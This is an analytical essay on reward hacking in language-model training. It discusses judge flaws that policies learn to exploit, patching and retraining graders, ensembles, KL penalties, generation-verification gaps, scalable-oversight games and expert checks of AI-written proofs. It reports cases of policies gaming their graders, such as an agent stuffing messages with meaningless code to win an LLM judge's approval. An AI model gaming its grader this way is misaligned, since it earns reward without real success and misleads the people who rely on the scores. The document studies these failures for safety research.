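The gain from a flaw is positive only if the judge accepts flawed answers more often than the policy's typical answer. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 65% of answers to easy ones. A flaw with a false-positive rate of 61% would gain about 1.0 on a hard problem and lose about 0.1 on an easy one.

Graders struggle to be precise on hard problems because the model rarely solves them, and group-normalized rewards add to the problem by giving each accepted exploit a larger update. Optimists want larger graders mainly for these tasks.

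The same calculation helps explain a disagreement about how much false positives matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes both sides. In one account, verifier error rates of up to 20% barely change the results of training. Errors slow the training but don't change where it ends, as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In the other account, training amplifies the errors and can collapse.

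Both accounts can be true, because the first treats wrong answers as one group. A judge can accept few wrong answers on average and still accept one kind, such as the proofs that skip a case, more often than right answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model was trained against a fixed, imperfect verifier, and its rewards rose while its correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

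### Do larger judges have fewer flaws?

Lyu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that policies discover these flaws unaided. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained policy contained any of the 14 flaws, so Lyu and colleagues seeded the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them. These examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs. Three control runs without seeding showed no exploitation. In six further runs, they seeded only two flaws, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total, and exposure again predicted which one the policy exploited first.

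The judges were also given the correct answer. A judge of essays or research plans isn't, so its flaws are probably subtler than accepting nonsense. A policy could exploit those flaws without seeding, because an overconfident tone or a missing control group occurs naturally in its first drafts.

Judges with more parameters didn't reliably have fewer of the known flaws. xVerify, a specialised judge with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted each flaw on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model fourteen times larger, accepted one flaw 86% of the time. The newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, had essentially one flaw, but accepted it on 85% of problems. The still newer Qwen3.8-27B accepted its worst flaw on only 1.5% of problems, too rarely for Lyu and colleagues to train a policy against it.

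The results for general models suggest that newer judges are more reliable, but they don't show that pretraining is the reason. The large judge with the fewest false positives was smaller than the one before it, and the small judge with the fewest was built for this one task. Also, other researchers had published the flaws before Lyu and colleagues ran their tests, so developers may have trained newer models to reject them. A low false-positive rate on 14 known flaws is weak evidence that a judge will reject flaws nobody has listed.

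### Patching the grader

A developer who notices an exploit can add a check that rejects it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes such a repair at Meta. The benchmark tests AI agents in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares the agent's actions that change something with a list of correct actions. Ordinary code checks details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and an LLM judge compares free text.

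When Froger and colleagues used this verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The agent filled its messages with increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted one of these messages even though it contained no meaningful information. Froger and colleagues then added a general check on the style of the message, which stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments. The new check was also a question to an LLM judge, so this result doesn't show that fixed rules can protect a grader.

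Good results on fixed tests would not have revealed the problem. On 450 hand-labelled runs by agents built on various models, 99% of the runs that the verifier accepted were real successes with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and 98% were with either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Llama judged everything in a single prompt, without the separate exact checks, the figure was 53%. Taking the checkable parts away from the judge helped far more than changing the model. Developers can add such checks without further pretraining, but code can check few parts of an essay.

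Lyu and colleagues tested patches that were fixed rules. They repeated four runs with one flaw blocked in each, and the policy exploited an unblocked flaw every time. In two runs they blocked the flaw with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same flaw as in the original run. In the other two they blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited first, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

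That supports Karpathy's view of patching, but the test was unusually hard on patches. The seeding had given the policy 14 flaws to exploit, so when one stopped earning reward, it could immediately switch to another. If the next flaw has a tenth of the exposure, the timing rule implies that the policy needs about ten times as many steps to exploit it. Patches therefore work well when the remaining flaws are rare in the policy's answers, but badly when many are common. A larger judge could help by starting with fewer common flaws, though the rules themselves don't improve with pretraining.

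### Retraining on fresh outputs

Developers can also retrain the grader on the policy's current answers, which brings them back within the range of its training data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter reference evaluator labelled the better answers, and a new reward model learned from the labels before training continued. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

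Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but a small amount remained after the fourth under every method tested. For most methods, gains in quality diminished after three rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining also predicts diminishing gains. At a fixed total distance, it predicts that the second round adds about 2.4 times as much as the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. When the policy continued from the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Restarting each round from the original policy was safer but limited how far it could improve. So a developer who repairs the grader may also have to discard some of the training done with the faulty one.

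Retraining the grader requires correct labels for the new answers. Wolf and colleagues' evaluator was at least 40 times larger than the reward models it labelled for, and no evaluator that much larger exists for the largest models. *Cooper* (2025) avoids human labels by updating the reward model during training, using rule-based checks and outside language models, and reports less reward hacking than with a fixed reward model. Rules can check little in a research plan, so the new labels would have to come from experts or a stronger judge.

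Using one model as both policy and grader keeps the grader up to date with the policy but creates new failures. *V₁* (2026) trains a model to solve problems and to grade its own current solutions. If the model also practises grading on pairs of wrong solutions, it can learn to write empty ones, because they are easy to recognise as wrong and it is rewarded for doing so. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns more generally that the policy and the grader can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It concludes that a model which supplies its own rewards still needs human preferences.

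More pretraining could reduce the work of retraining a judge if larger judges can learn a whole class of flaws from a few examples. Karpathy's concession suggests they might, but we can't tell from reward models with 70 and 160 million parameters.

### Combining several graders

A flaw in one grader matters less if its scores are combined with those of graders that don't share the flaw. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) trained policies against ensembles, groups of reward models whose scores were combined, and found that they did better than single reward models. Ensembles generalized better when their members had been pretrained separately, from different random starting points, than when the members differed only in later training. But the policies still learned to produce answers that every member overrated, because all the members made similar errors.

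Shared errors limit how much an ensemble of graders can help. If three graders each accept 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept the same wrong answer only 0.0125% of the time. But if 1% of wrong answers fool all three graders because of flaws they share, the ensemble accepts at least 1%, about 80 times as many. Training then favours answers that exploit the shared flaws, since these are the only exploits that still reliably earn a reward.

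Larger reward models also help, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that enlarging them isn't always practical because they start from extensively pretrained language models. Ensembles seem to benefit from separate pretraining runs rather than one bigger run. It isn't known whether larger models share fewer errors, and they could share more if developers train them on nearly the same text.

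### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty needs no new labels or graders. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it the standard structural bound on reward hacking, but *Wrong the Same Way* notes that developers often use little or none in practice. Lyu and colleagues used none, so their experiment doesn't show how well a penalty would have limited the exploits. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early.

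Its main weakness is that it limits real improvement as well. The smallest KL that can raise the share of some kind of answer from q to α is

KL = α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)).

Raising the share of right answers from 1% to 50% requires a KL divergence from the original model of at least 1.6 nats. The same divergence would let a flaw that originally appeared in one answer in 1,000 spread to about a third of all answers. The KL penalty would be about the same for both changes, so the developer still relies on the grader to favour right answers over flawed ones.

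A larger pretrained policy eases this trade-off. If 10% of its answers are right at the start, it needs a KL of only about 0.5 to reach 50%, and at that KL the same flaw could spread to at most 13% of answers. This benefit comes from a better policy, not a better grader, and it lasts only while the tasks stay the same.

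## Does the grader keep its advantage when the trained model grows too?

A developer who pretrains a larger model can use it as a grader, but will usually want to train it as a policy too. A larger grader catches more errors, but a larger policy makes fewer errors and subtler ones, so graders have to keep an advantage over the policies they grade as well as become more accurate on a fixed set of answers. Experiments in which models grade their own work suggest that graders often have this advantage, but it is small, varies greatly between tasks and doesn't last long in training.

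### Measuring the advantage

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the generation-verification gap a formal definition. One model, the generator f, writes many answers to each question. A verifier g, which can be the same model, scores them, and the researchers keep only the answers with high scores. If J is the average quality of a set of answers, then

gap(f, g) = J(answers that g keeps) − J(all answers by f).

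If 60% of all answers are right and 66% of the kept ones are, the gap is 6 points. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which they average over questions:

relative gap = (quality after filtering − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before).

In the example, filtering achieves 6 of the 40 points that were available, or 15%.

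The gap and the relative gap can move in opposite directions even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. When half of the generator's answers are right, 57% of the accepted ones are right, a gap of 7 points and a relative gap of 14%. When 90% of the generator's answers are right, 92% of the accepted ones are right, so the gap falls to 2 points while the relative gap rises to 23%. A rising relative gap is therefore weak evidence that verification has improved.

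### What happened as models grew

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored each of them from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for the Qwen-1.5 family when only answers scoring at least 8 were kept.

| Parameters | Right answers before filtering | Gap, in points | Relative gap |
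|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap rose with pretraining compute, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap stayed near 2 points for models with 4 billion parameters or more.

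Part of the rise comes from the arithmetic above. When a filter is weak and its error rates stay fixed, the relative gap is roughly proportional to the generator's accuracy. The increase in accuracy from 33% to 75% alone would have raised the relative gap from 3% to about 7%. It reached 15%, so the larger models were probably better at verifying too, even though their own mistakes should have been harder to spot. The trend was weaker in the Qwen-2 family, where the relative gap rose from 13.7% at 7 billion parameters to 14.3% at 72 billion.

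Song and colleagues also had models check each other's answers, to separate the effect of a better verifier from that of a better generator. The gap grew as the verifier became more capable with the generator held fixed, and shrank as the generator became more capable with the verifier held fixed. A new generation of models brings both effects, while optimists who point to better graders are describing only the first.

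These results are for base models, but developers usually grade with models that have had further training. Among those models, the trend disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 but held for Llama-2, based on only three Llama-2 models. Song and colleagues had expected noisier results for models with further training, partly because some developers already include self-improvement in that training.

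When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had accepted, the grader's advantage fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds. This took about as long at 72 billion parameters as at 7 billion. The answers also became less varied, so a large batch of attempts was less likely to contain a right one than before training.

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model's own verdicts with those of the 72-billion-parameter model didn't prevent this loss of variety, because on some questions the policy converged on wrong answers that the larger verifier marked correct. The loss didn't occur with true labels. Even a verifier ten times the size of the policy made errors that training could reinforce.

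### Tasks with no gap

On some tasks, the models had no clear advantage as graders to begin with. When Song and colleagues asked Qwen-2 models trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one point at every model size, including the largest, which answered 41% correctly. They suggest that a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either.

Later work qualifies this explanation. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating invented facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, though in one small model it lasted throughout training.

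Davidson and colleagues found the same sequence when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about an event, the models could neither state nor verify the result. With more coverage they could verify it, and with still more they could do both. Song's trivia questions may have included few facts that models could verify but not state, though the two studies also measured the gap differently. If the sequence holds generally, more pretraining text would give graders an advantage on obscure facts and remove it on better-known ones.

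The models also kept accepting outdated answers as correct, even after training on a new answer had stopped them from giving the old one. A grader with this weakness would pass outdated claims, and training on more text would help only if some of it identified the old answer as wrong.

Song and colleagues' sudoku test shows that models can struggle to check work even when checking is easy in principle. Checking a filled grid takes far less work than solving one, yet on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, gained much from checking their own solutions. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, filtering solutions this way raised accuracy from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked math in pretraining but little checked sudoku. If so, scale can give a grader an advantage that smaller models lack, and tasks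 that people rarely write about may require a larger model before that advantage appears.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps. They didn't test the aesthetic kind, in which a reader recognises great prose but couldn't write it. Essays and research plans need all three kinds of judgment, so trivia and sudoku aren't close substitutes for them.

### Judges no larger than the policy

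*RLLM*, a paper from Facebook Research, describes training a policy against judges larger than it. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues call a capability gap between judge and policy essential, but their results suggest a looser requirement. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on math problems whose answers a simple program can't check, and gave the judge no reference answers. They tested the judges on 100 held-out answers from the policy, and the policy on five math contests.

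| Judge | Judge's accuracy | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 57% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained as a judge | 57% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 70% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 81% | 43.4% |

The policy improved even when its judge was a copy of the same model with a grading prompt. That judge was barely better than guessing, but a weak signal can still help if its errors are mostly random. However, one 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the policy's score to 29.8%. The further gain from training the judge required the larger judge. The small judge barely improved when trained on its own model's answers, while the large one improved by 11 points.

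The benefit of training the judge also depended on which model's answers it was trained on. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on answers from other models instead of the policy's own, the policy reached 40.4% or 41.1%, slightly less than with the untrained judge.

They also repeated part of the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter policy, which started at 57.7%. It reached 61.8% with a prompted copy of itself as the judge and 62.3% with a trained 32-billion-parameter judge. Self-judging added about 4 points for both policies, but the extra gain from the larger judge fell from 4.6 points with the smaller policy to 0.6 with the larger one. This may be because the judge was 19 times as large as the smaller policy but only 4 times as large as the larger one.

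A company's largest model has no larger judge, so the self-judging runs are the closest comparison. They are mildly encouraging, and they agree with Raychev and colleagues' finding that a bigger judge helped even when it was already as large as the policy. But two policy sizes are too few to show a trend, and contest math is not open-ended. Whitehouse and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter policy judge its own answers to ordinary chat prompts, and its win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 33% to 62%. However, GPT-4.1 decided those wins, so the policy may have learned to produce answers that language models rate highly.

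The company could also keep its largest model as a grader and train a smaller model for customers. Larger graders would then improve most products, but not the most capable model, which matters most for forecasts.

### A weak grader with help from an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how much of an expert's value a policy can get by grading itself. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. The grader was the same model as the policy. A stronger model stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It graded samples from the runs to show whether quality had actually improved, so the measurements include no human judgments.

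Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. These gains set the upper end of the scale:

share of the gap recovered = (gain with the weak grader) / (gain with the expert).

With a simple grading prompt, the weak grader recovered 8% (about 3 points) for the stories and 39% (about 7 points) for the plans. After that, usually within a few hundred steps, the expert's scores began to fall while the weak grader's kept rising. The more capable model recovered more, but the tasks and experts also differed, so this doesn't show that the advantage grows with capability.

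Ye and Benton then stopped training at intervals, collected the expert's written assessments of new outputs and used them to repair the grader. Putting the advice into the grading prompt recovered at most about 35% of the gap, and for the research plans it did no better than the simple prompt. Fine-tuning the grader on the written assessments recovered about 80% of the gap for the stories with up to 20 times fewer expert grades than direct training needed, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer.

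When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the expert's numerical grades alone, the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps of every update. A grader trained only on the written criticism did as well as one trained on both.

A grader of the policy's own size could support the full improvement as long as a better judge regularly corrected it, so pretraining scale was not what limited these graders. This fits the cautious version of the optimists' argument, in which progress depends on how fast experts can supply judgments. The hardest case remains open, because human experts can't grade tens of thousands of outputs as Opus could. Even training on the expert's own scores eventually made the outputs repetitive, and Ye and Benton stopped those runs manually.

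They also tested whether a developer can predict a grader's usefulness without a training run. Let A be an answer's advantage according to the weak grader and R its score from the expert. If each update makes answers more likely in proportion to A, the expert's average score should change by about

ΔJ ≈ η × average(A × R),

where η is the size of the step. Since the advantages for each prompt average zero, any positive correlation between the two graders predicts an improvement.

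In practice, the correlation was only a rough guide. Among graders built in similar ways, those with a higher starting correlation usually trained better policies. But the correlation fell during training, and the expert's score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive. A more exact version of the formula also predicted improvement far too often. Ye and Benton suggest that quality rises gradually but can collapse suddenly, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. Measuring the correlation properly also took about 1,000 expert grades, so using it instead of checking the policy's outputs would still require a lot of expert grading.

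### When grader and policy make the same mistakes

Two models that are right equally often can still correct each other if they are wrong about different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are, using a version of Cohen's kappa that adjusts for how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A κ of 0 means the models' mistakes overlap only by chance, and a κ of 1 means they give the same answers.

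For yes-or-no questions, κ translates directly into a false-positive rate. Suppose the grader can check an answer only by working out the question itself, and that both models make mistakes on a share e of questions. The share of the policy's wrong answers that the grader accepts is then

f = e + κ(1 − e).

If both models are wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, the grader accepts 10% of the policy's wrong answers. If κ is 0.5, it accepts 55%. If both models improve until they are wrong on only 1% of questions, the grader accepts 1% of the policy's wrong answers when errors are independent, but still about 50% when κ is 0.5. So as the grader and policy improve together, the similarity of their errors soon matters more than their accuracy. The grader would accept fewer wrong answers if it were better at checking answers than the policy is at producing them, so the size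 of this generation-verification gap matters.

Goel and colleagues report that leading models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This is evidence against expecting larger graders from other companies to provide independent judgments. However, in the rubric tests described earlier, three frontier models shared only a small part of their errors, although that raw overlap is not the same measure as κ.

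Judges also gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers by 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key, and all nine showed this favouritism even after adjustment for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The effect was generally weaker for larger judges, so scale seems to reduce favouritism even as it makes errors more alike.

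Differences between models can be useful in training too. In 2023, researchers introduced weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than the weaker one. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models and found larger gains on tasks where the two differed more. These results show that a supervisor doesn't always have to be better than its student. But the student learned from a fixed set of labels, so it couldn't search for answers the supervisor overrated.

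### Overseeing a stronger model

When the trained model becomes more capable than its grader, how much worse the grader does depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role and compared it with the model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. As general Elo increased, Elo in a role stayed roughly flat while models were too weak to play, then rose linearly, and could level off again once a model had mastered the game.

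On the rising part, let m_G be the number of rating points that the overseer gains per point of general ability, and m_H the same number for its opponent. If both models become D points more capable, the overseer's lead changes by

(m_G − m_H) × D.

Suppose the overseer's slope, m_G, is 1, its opponent's slope, m_H, is 0.5, and the two start out even. If both models gain 200 points, the overseer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%. If the slopes are swapped, it falls to 36%. Equal progress can therefore help or hurt the grader, depending on the slopes, which Engels and colleagues found differed greatly between games.

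Debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges them, was the most favourable to the grader. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. On another set, greater capability helped neither side much.

Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate the success of a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 85% of the time have only a 52% chance of all succeeding. For a final model 400 points above the first overseer, they estimated a 51.7% chance of success for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

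These results are extrapolations from fitted lines, and the opponents had instructions to defeat the overseer, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a reward-trained policy is to exploit its grader. The same 400-point gap gave very different results on different tasks, which suggests that task design can matter as much as grader size.

### What a grader can have that the policy lacks

Optimists can reply that a grader doesn't need to be larger than the policy to have an advantage over it. The grader can spend longer on an answer than the policy did, run the code in a research plan, look up the papers an essay cites, or compare the answer with a reference solution the policy never saw.

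The clearest evidence is for giving the grader a reference answer. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-1.7B judged 71% of answers correctly with a reference, about the same as a 32-billion-parameter model, nineteen times its size, did without one. With a reference, the larger model's accuracy rose from 70% to 87%, and to 92% after it was also trained as a judge.

Reference answers helped the trained policies less than they helped the judges. With the small prompted judge, they raised the policy's math score from 38.8% to 40.7%. With the large trained judge, the score was 43.4% without references and 43.2% with them. Reference answers are also hard to get for open-ended work. A developer may have one good research plan for a problem, but a different plan could be just as good, and for the hardest problems nobody has written a good plan yet.

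A model can also gain more from judging its own answers if it checks them in several ways. Song and colleagues kept only answers that passed all three verification methods they combined. For the largest Qwen-2 model, this raised the gap from 2.5 points with the best single method to 3.7. Extra grading time can also help.

Giving the grader extra time may not preserve its advantage, because the policy can learn to use extra time too. If a grader finds mistakes by rereading a proof three times, training rewards a policy that rereads its proof before answering, and the grader then finds fewer mistakes on its third reading. Similarly, Song and colleagues expected their gap to disappear because a model grading itself adds no new information.

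Information from outside the model can preserve the grader's advantage as both models grow. When the grader runs a plan's code and the code crashes, it gets information that the policy may not have had, however capable both models are. The advantage depends on how quickly and cheaply such tests produce results. Code takes seconds to run, a battery experiment takes weeks, and a business strategy may take years to test.

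## What do graders of frontier work show?

Experts have to read much of the most advanced work that AI systems now produce, such as research proofs and professional reports, because it can't be tested quickly or cheaply. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare experts' verdicts with those of automated graders. The graders come close to experts on narrow pass-or-fail questions, but they still accept a good deal of flawed research mathematics. It is harder to tell whether newer generations of graders are better, because the work they grade has also become more difficult.

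### Research-level proofs

The Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, asked for proofs of new formulas for constants such as π. A computer can check such a formula to many digits, but that doesn't show whether a written proof is correct. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 137 submissions, most or all written with AI, to eight questions. Mathematicians marked each proof as correct, partial or having major issues. Three models, none of them its developer's strongest, then marked the same proofs.

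Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same verdict as the mathematicians on 73.7% of proofs, Claude Haiku 5.5 on 65.7% and GPT-6 Luna on 59.1%. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched the mathematicians' on 39.4%.

Sorani and colleagues also built a pipeline to help the judges. Scripts run the submitted code and list any gaps in the formal proofs. The model summarises the proof and the code separately, then compares the summaries before giving a verdict. They report false positives as a share of all verdicts. The false-positive rates below are instead shares of the flawed submissions, with the three judges combined.

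| Mathematicians' verdict | Proofs accepted as correct, judge alone | Proofs, with pipeline | Code accepted as correct, judge alone | Code, with pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 26% | 18% | 36% | 17% |
| Major issues | 4% | 3% | 16% | 10% |
| Either | 12% | 8% | 30% | 15% |

The judges rarely accepted proofs with major issues, but they accepted about a quarter of the partly complete ones. This fits the earlier evidence that omissions are harder for graders to catch than visible mistakes.

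A false-positive rate of 12% is low enough for some purposes. The judges alone accepted 72% of the correct proofs, and since 39% of all the proofs were correct, about 80% of the ones they accepted were correct. If only 1% of all the proofs had been correct, the same error rates would have meant that about 6% of the accepted proofs were correct.

The pipeline made the judges stricter about proofs without making them more accurate. They accepted fewer flawed proofs but marked down 36% of correct ones, up from 28%, and overall agreement fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. For code, agreement rose from 54.2%, no better than calling every submission partial, to 63.3%. Running the code may have given the judges information they couldn't get by reading it, but Sorani and colleagues didn't test the parts of the pipeline separately. The code also consisted of algebra programs and formal proofs, so the result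 is weak evidence about ordinary software.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. One person graded each part of a submission, with help from AI summaries that flagged possible problems. If the summaries didn't flag an error and the grader missed it, the flawed proof would count as correct, which would make the judges look better than they are.

### Olympiad proofs

Olympiad problems come with reference solutions and marking schemes, which make grading easier. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) created 48 flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct ones from the 2025 United States olympiad. They had experts grade the flawed solutions from 0 to 7 and measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa in which a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

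The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76. All the models stayed below 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, as in most open-ended work, the best model reached only 0.53.

Several models also gave marks that were too high. Given the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.24 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Extra marks would do harm in GRPO if they went to particular kinds of flawed answer, but not if every answer got the same bonus.

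*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, warns that inserting errors can produce strange ones that would not arise in practice. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing judges on 435 model-written proofs in which any errors were the models' own. Experts passed 22% of the proofs, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with them 78% of the time but have a kappa of 0. The inexpensive judges in the study had kappas between 0.61 and 0.73. But the proofs came from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all 2025 models, so some of the judges were grading the work of an earlier generation.

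In some fields, experts disagree with each other nearly as much as they disagree with LLM judges. On graduate-level graph theory, *GTBench* (2026) reports kappas between 0.48 and 0.77 for pairs of experts and between 0.48 and 0.64 for an expert and the LLM judge. The judge seemed to have trouble with subtle errors in definitions, and on one topic it disagreed with the experts about the main kind of mistake.

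Developers already use such graders to track their own progress. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind applied one to about 170 internal models while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Across 14 public models, the grader's average scores correlated with human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones.

Those correlations don't show that the grader is reliable on single proofs. If its errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of an average over 30 proofs is 2/√30, or about 0.37 points. That is good enough to rank models that differ by a point or more. Reinforcement learning needs accurate grades on single proofs, because each update depends on which of a few answers to the same problem scored higher.

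### More checking with the same model

A developer can improve a grader without changing the pretrained model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes OSVerify, an open-source proof checker from Liu's group at Stanford and elsewhere. One agent splits a proof into parts and proposes possible errors. A second agent decides whether each proposed error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. This design uses the fact that a model can often recognise an error it couldn't find itself once the error is pointed out.

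The tests used GPT-OSS-120B, deliberately chosen as a weak model for the task. The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method accepted while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. The last column uses proofs of problems from First Proof, a set that mathematicians took from their own current research.

| Method | University contest proofs (Putnam) | Olympiad proofs (Hard2Verify) | Research proofs (First Proof) |
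|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 judgments | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a trained second agent | 10% | 17% | 38% |

A rate of 100% means the judge could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. A better procedure using the same pretrained model more than halved the false-positive rate on research proofs. It also beat voting when both used the same amount of computing. Training the second agent with rewards for correct verdicts helped most on the Putnam proofs and much less on the research proofs.

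The samples are small. The First Proof test contained 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allowed only one wrongful rejection. Even the best method accepted more than a third of the wrong research proofs, which would be far too many for training if correct proofs were rare.

Ospanov and colleagues also found that extra computation helps. In their method, the model writes an argument for each grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges which argument is fairest, with more checks on the close cases. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its average overgrading from 1.35 points to 0.34. But the method needs a reference solution, so developers can't use it on unsolved problems.

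### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published have a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Someone has to read the other proofs to check them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. He is most concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

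The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also revised 14 more. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts with finding them.

Later checks found more mistakes. Liu reports that OSVerify, now using GPT-6 Astra, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven of the frontier mathematics manuscripts. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which a weaker review by OpenAI's own model had missed. The main conclusions held after the proofs were revised.

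These eleven manuscripts claimed progress on prominent problems and weren't a random sample, so we can't infer an error rate for the whole collection. We also can't tell from them how many errors OSVerify missed. Measuring that would require experts to read the proofs in full, which is the work automated graders are supposed to save.

Reading the manuscripts is slow. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field, found seven relevant, and said only one was formally verified. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept them. Poor writing adds to the delay, because some experts couldn't follow papers on problems they knew well.

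OpenAI had met the same difficulty in February, when it tried ten First Proof problems. It wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that experts rejected one OpenAI had been confident about. OpenAI's checking had included exchanges between its internal model and ChatGPT.

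### Formal proofs and answer keys

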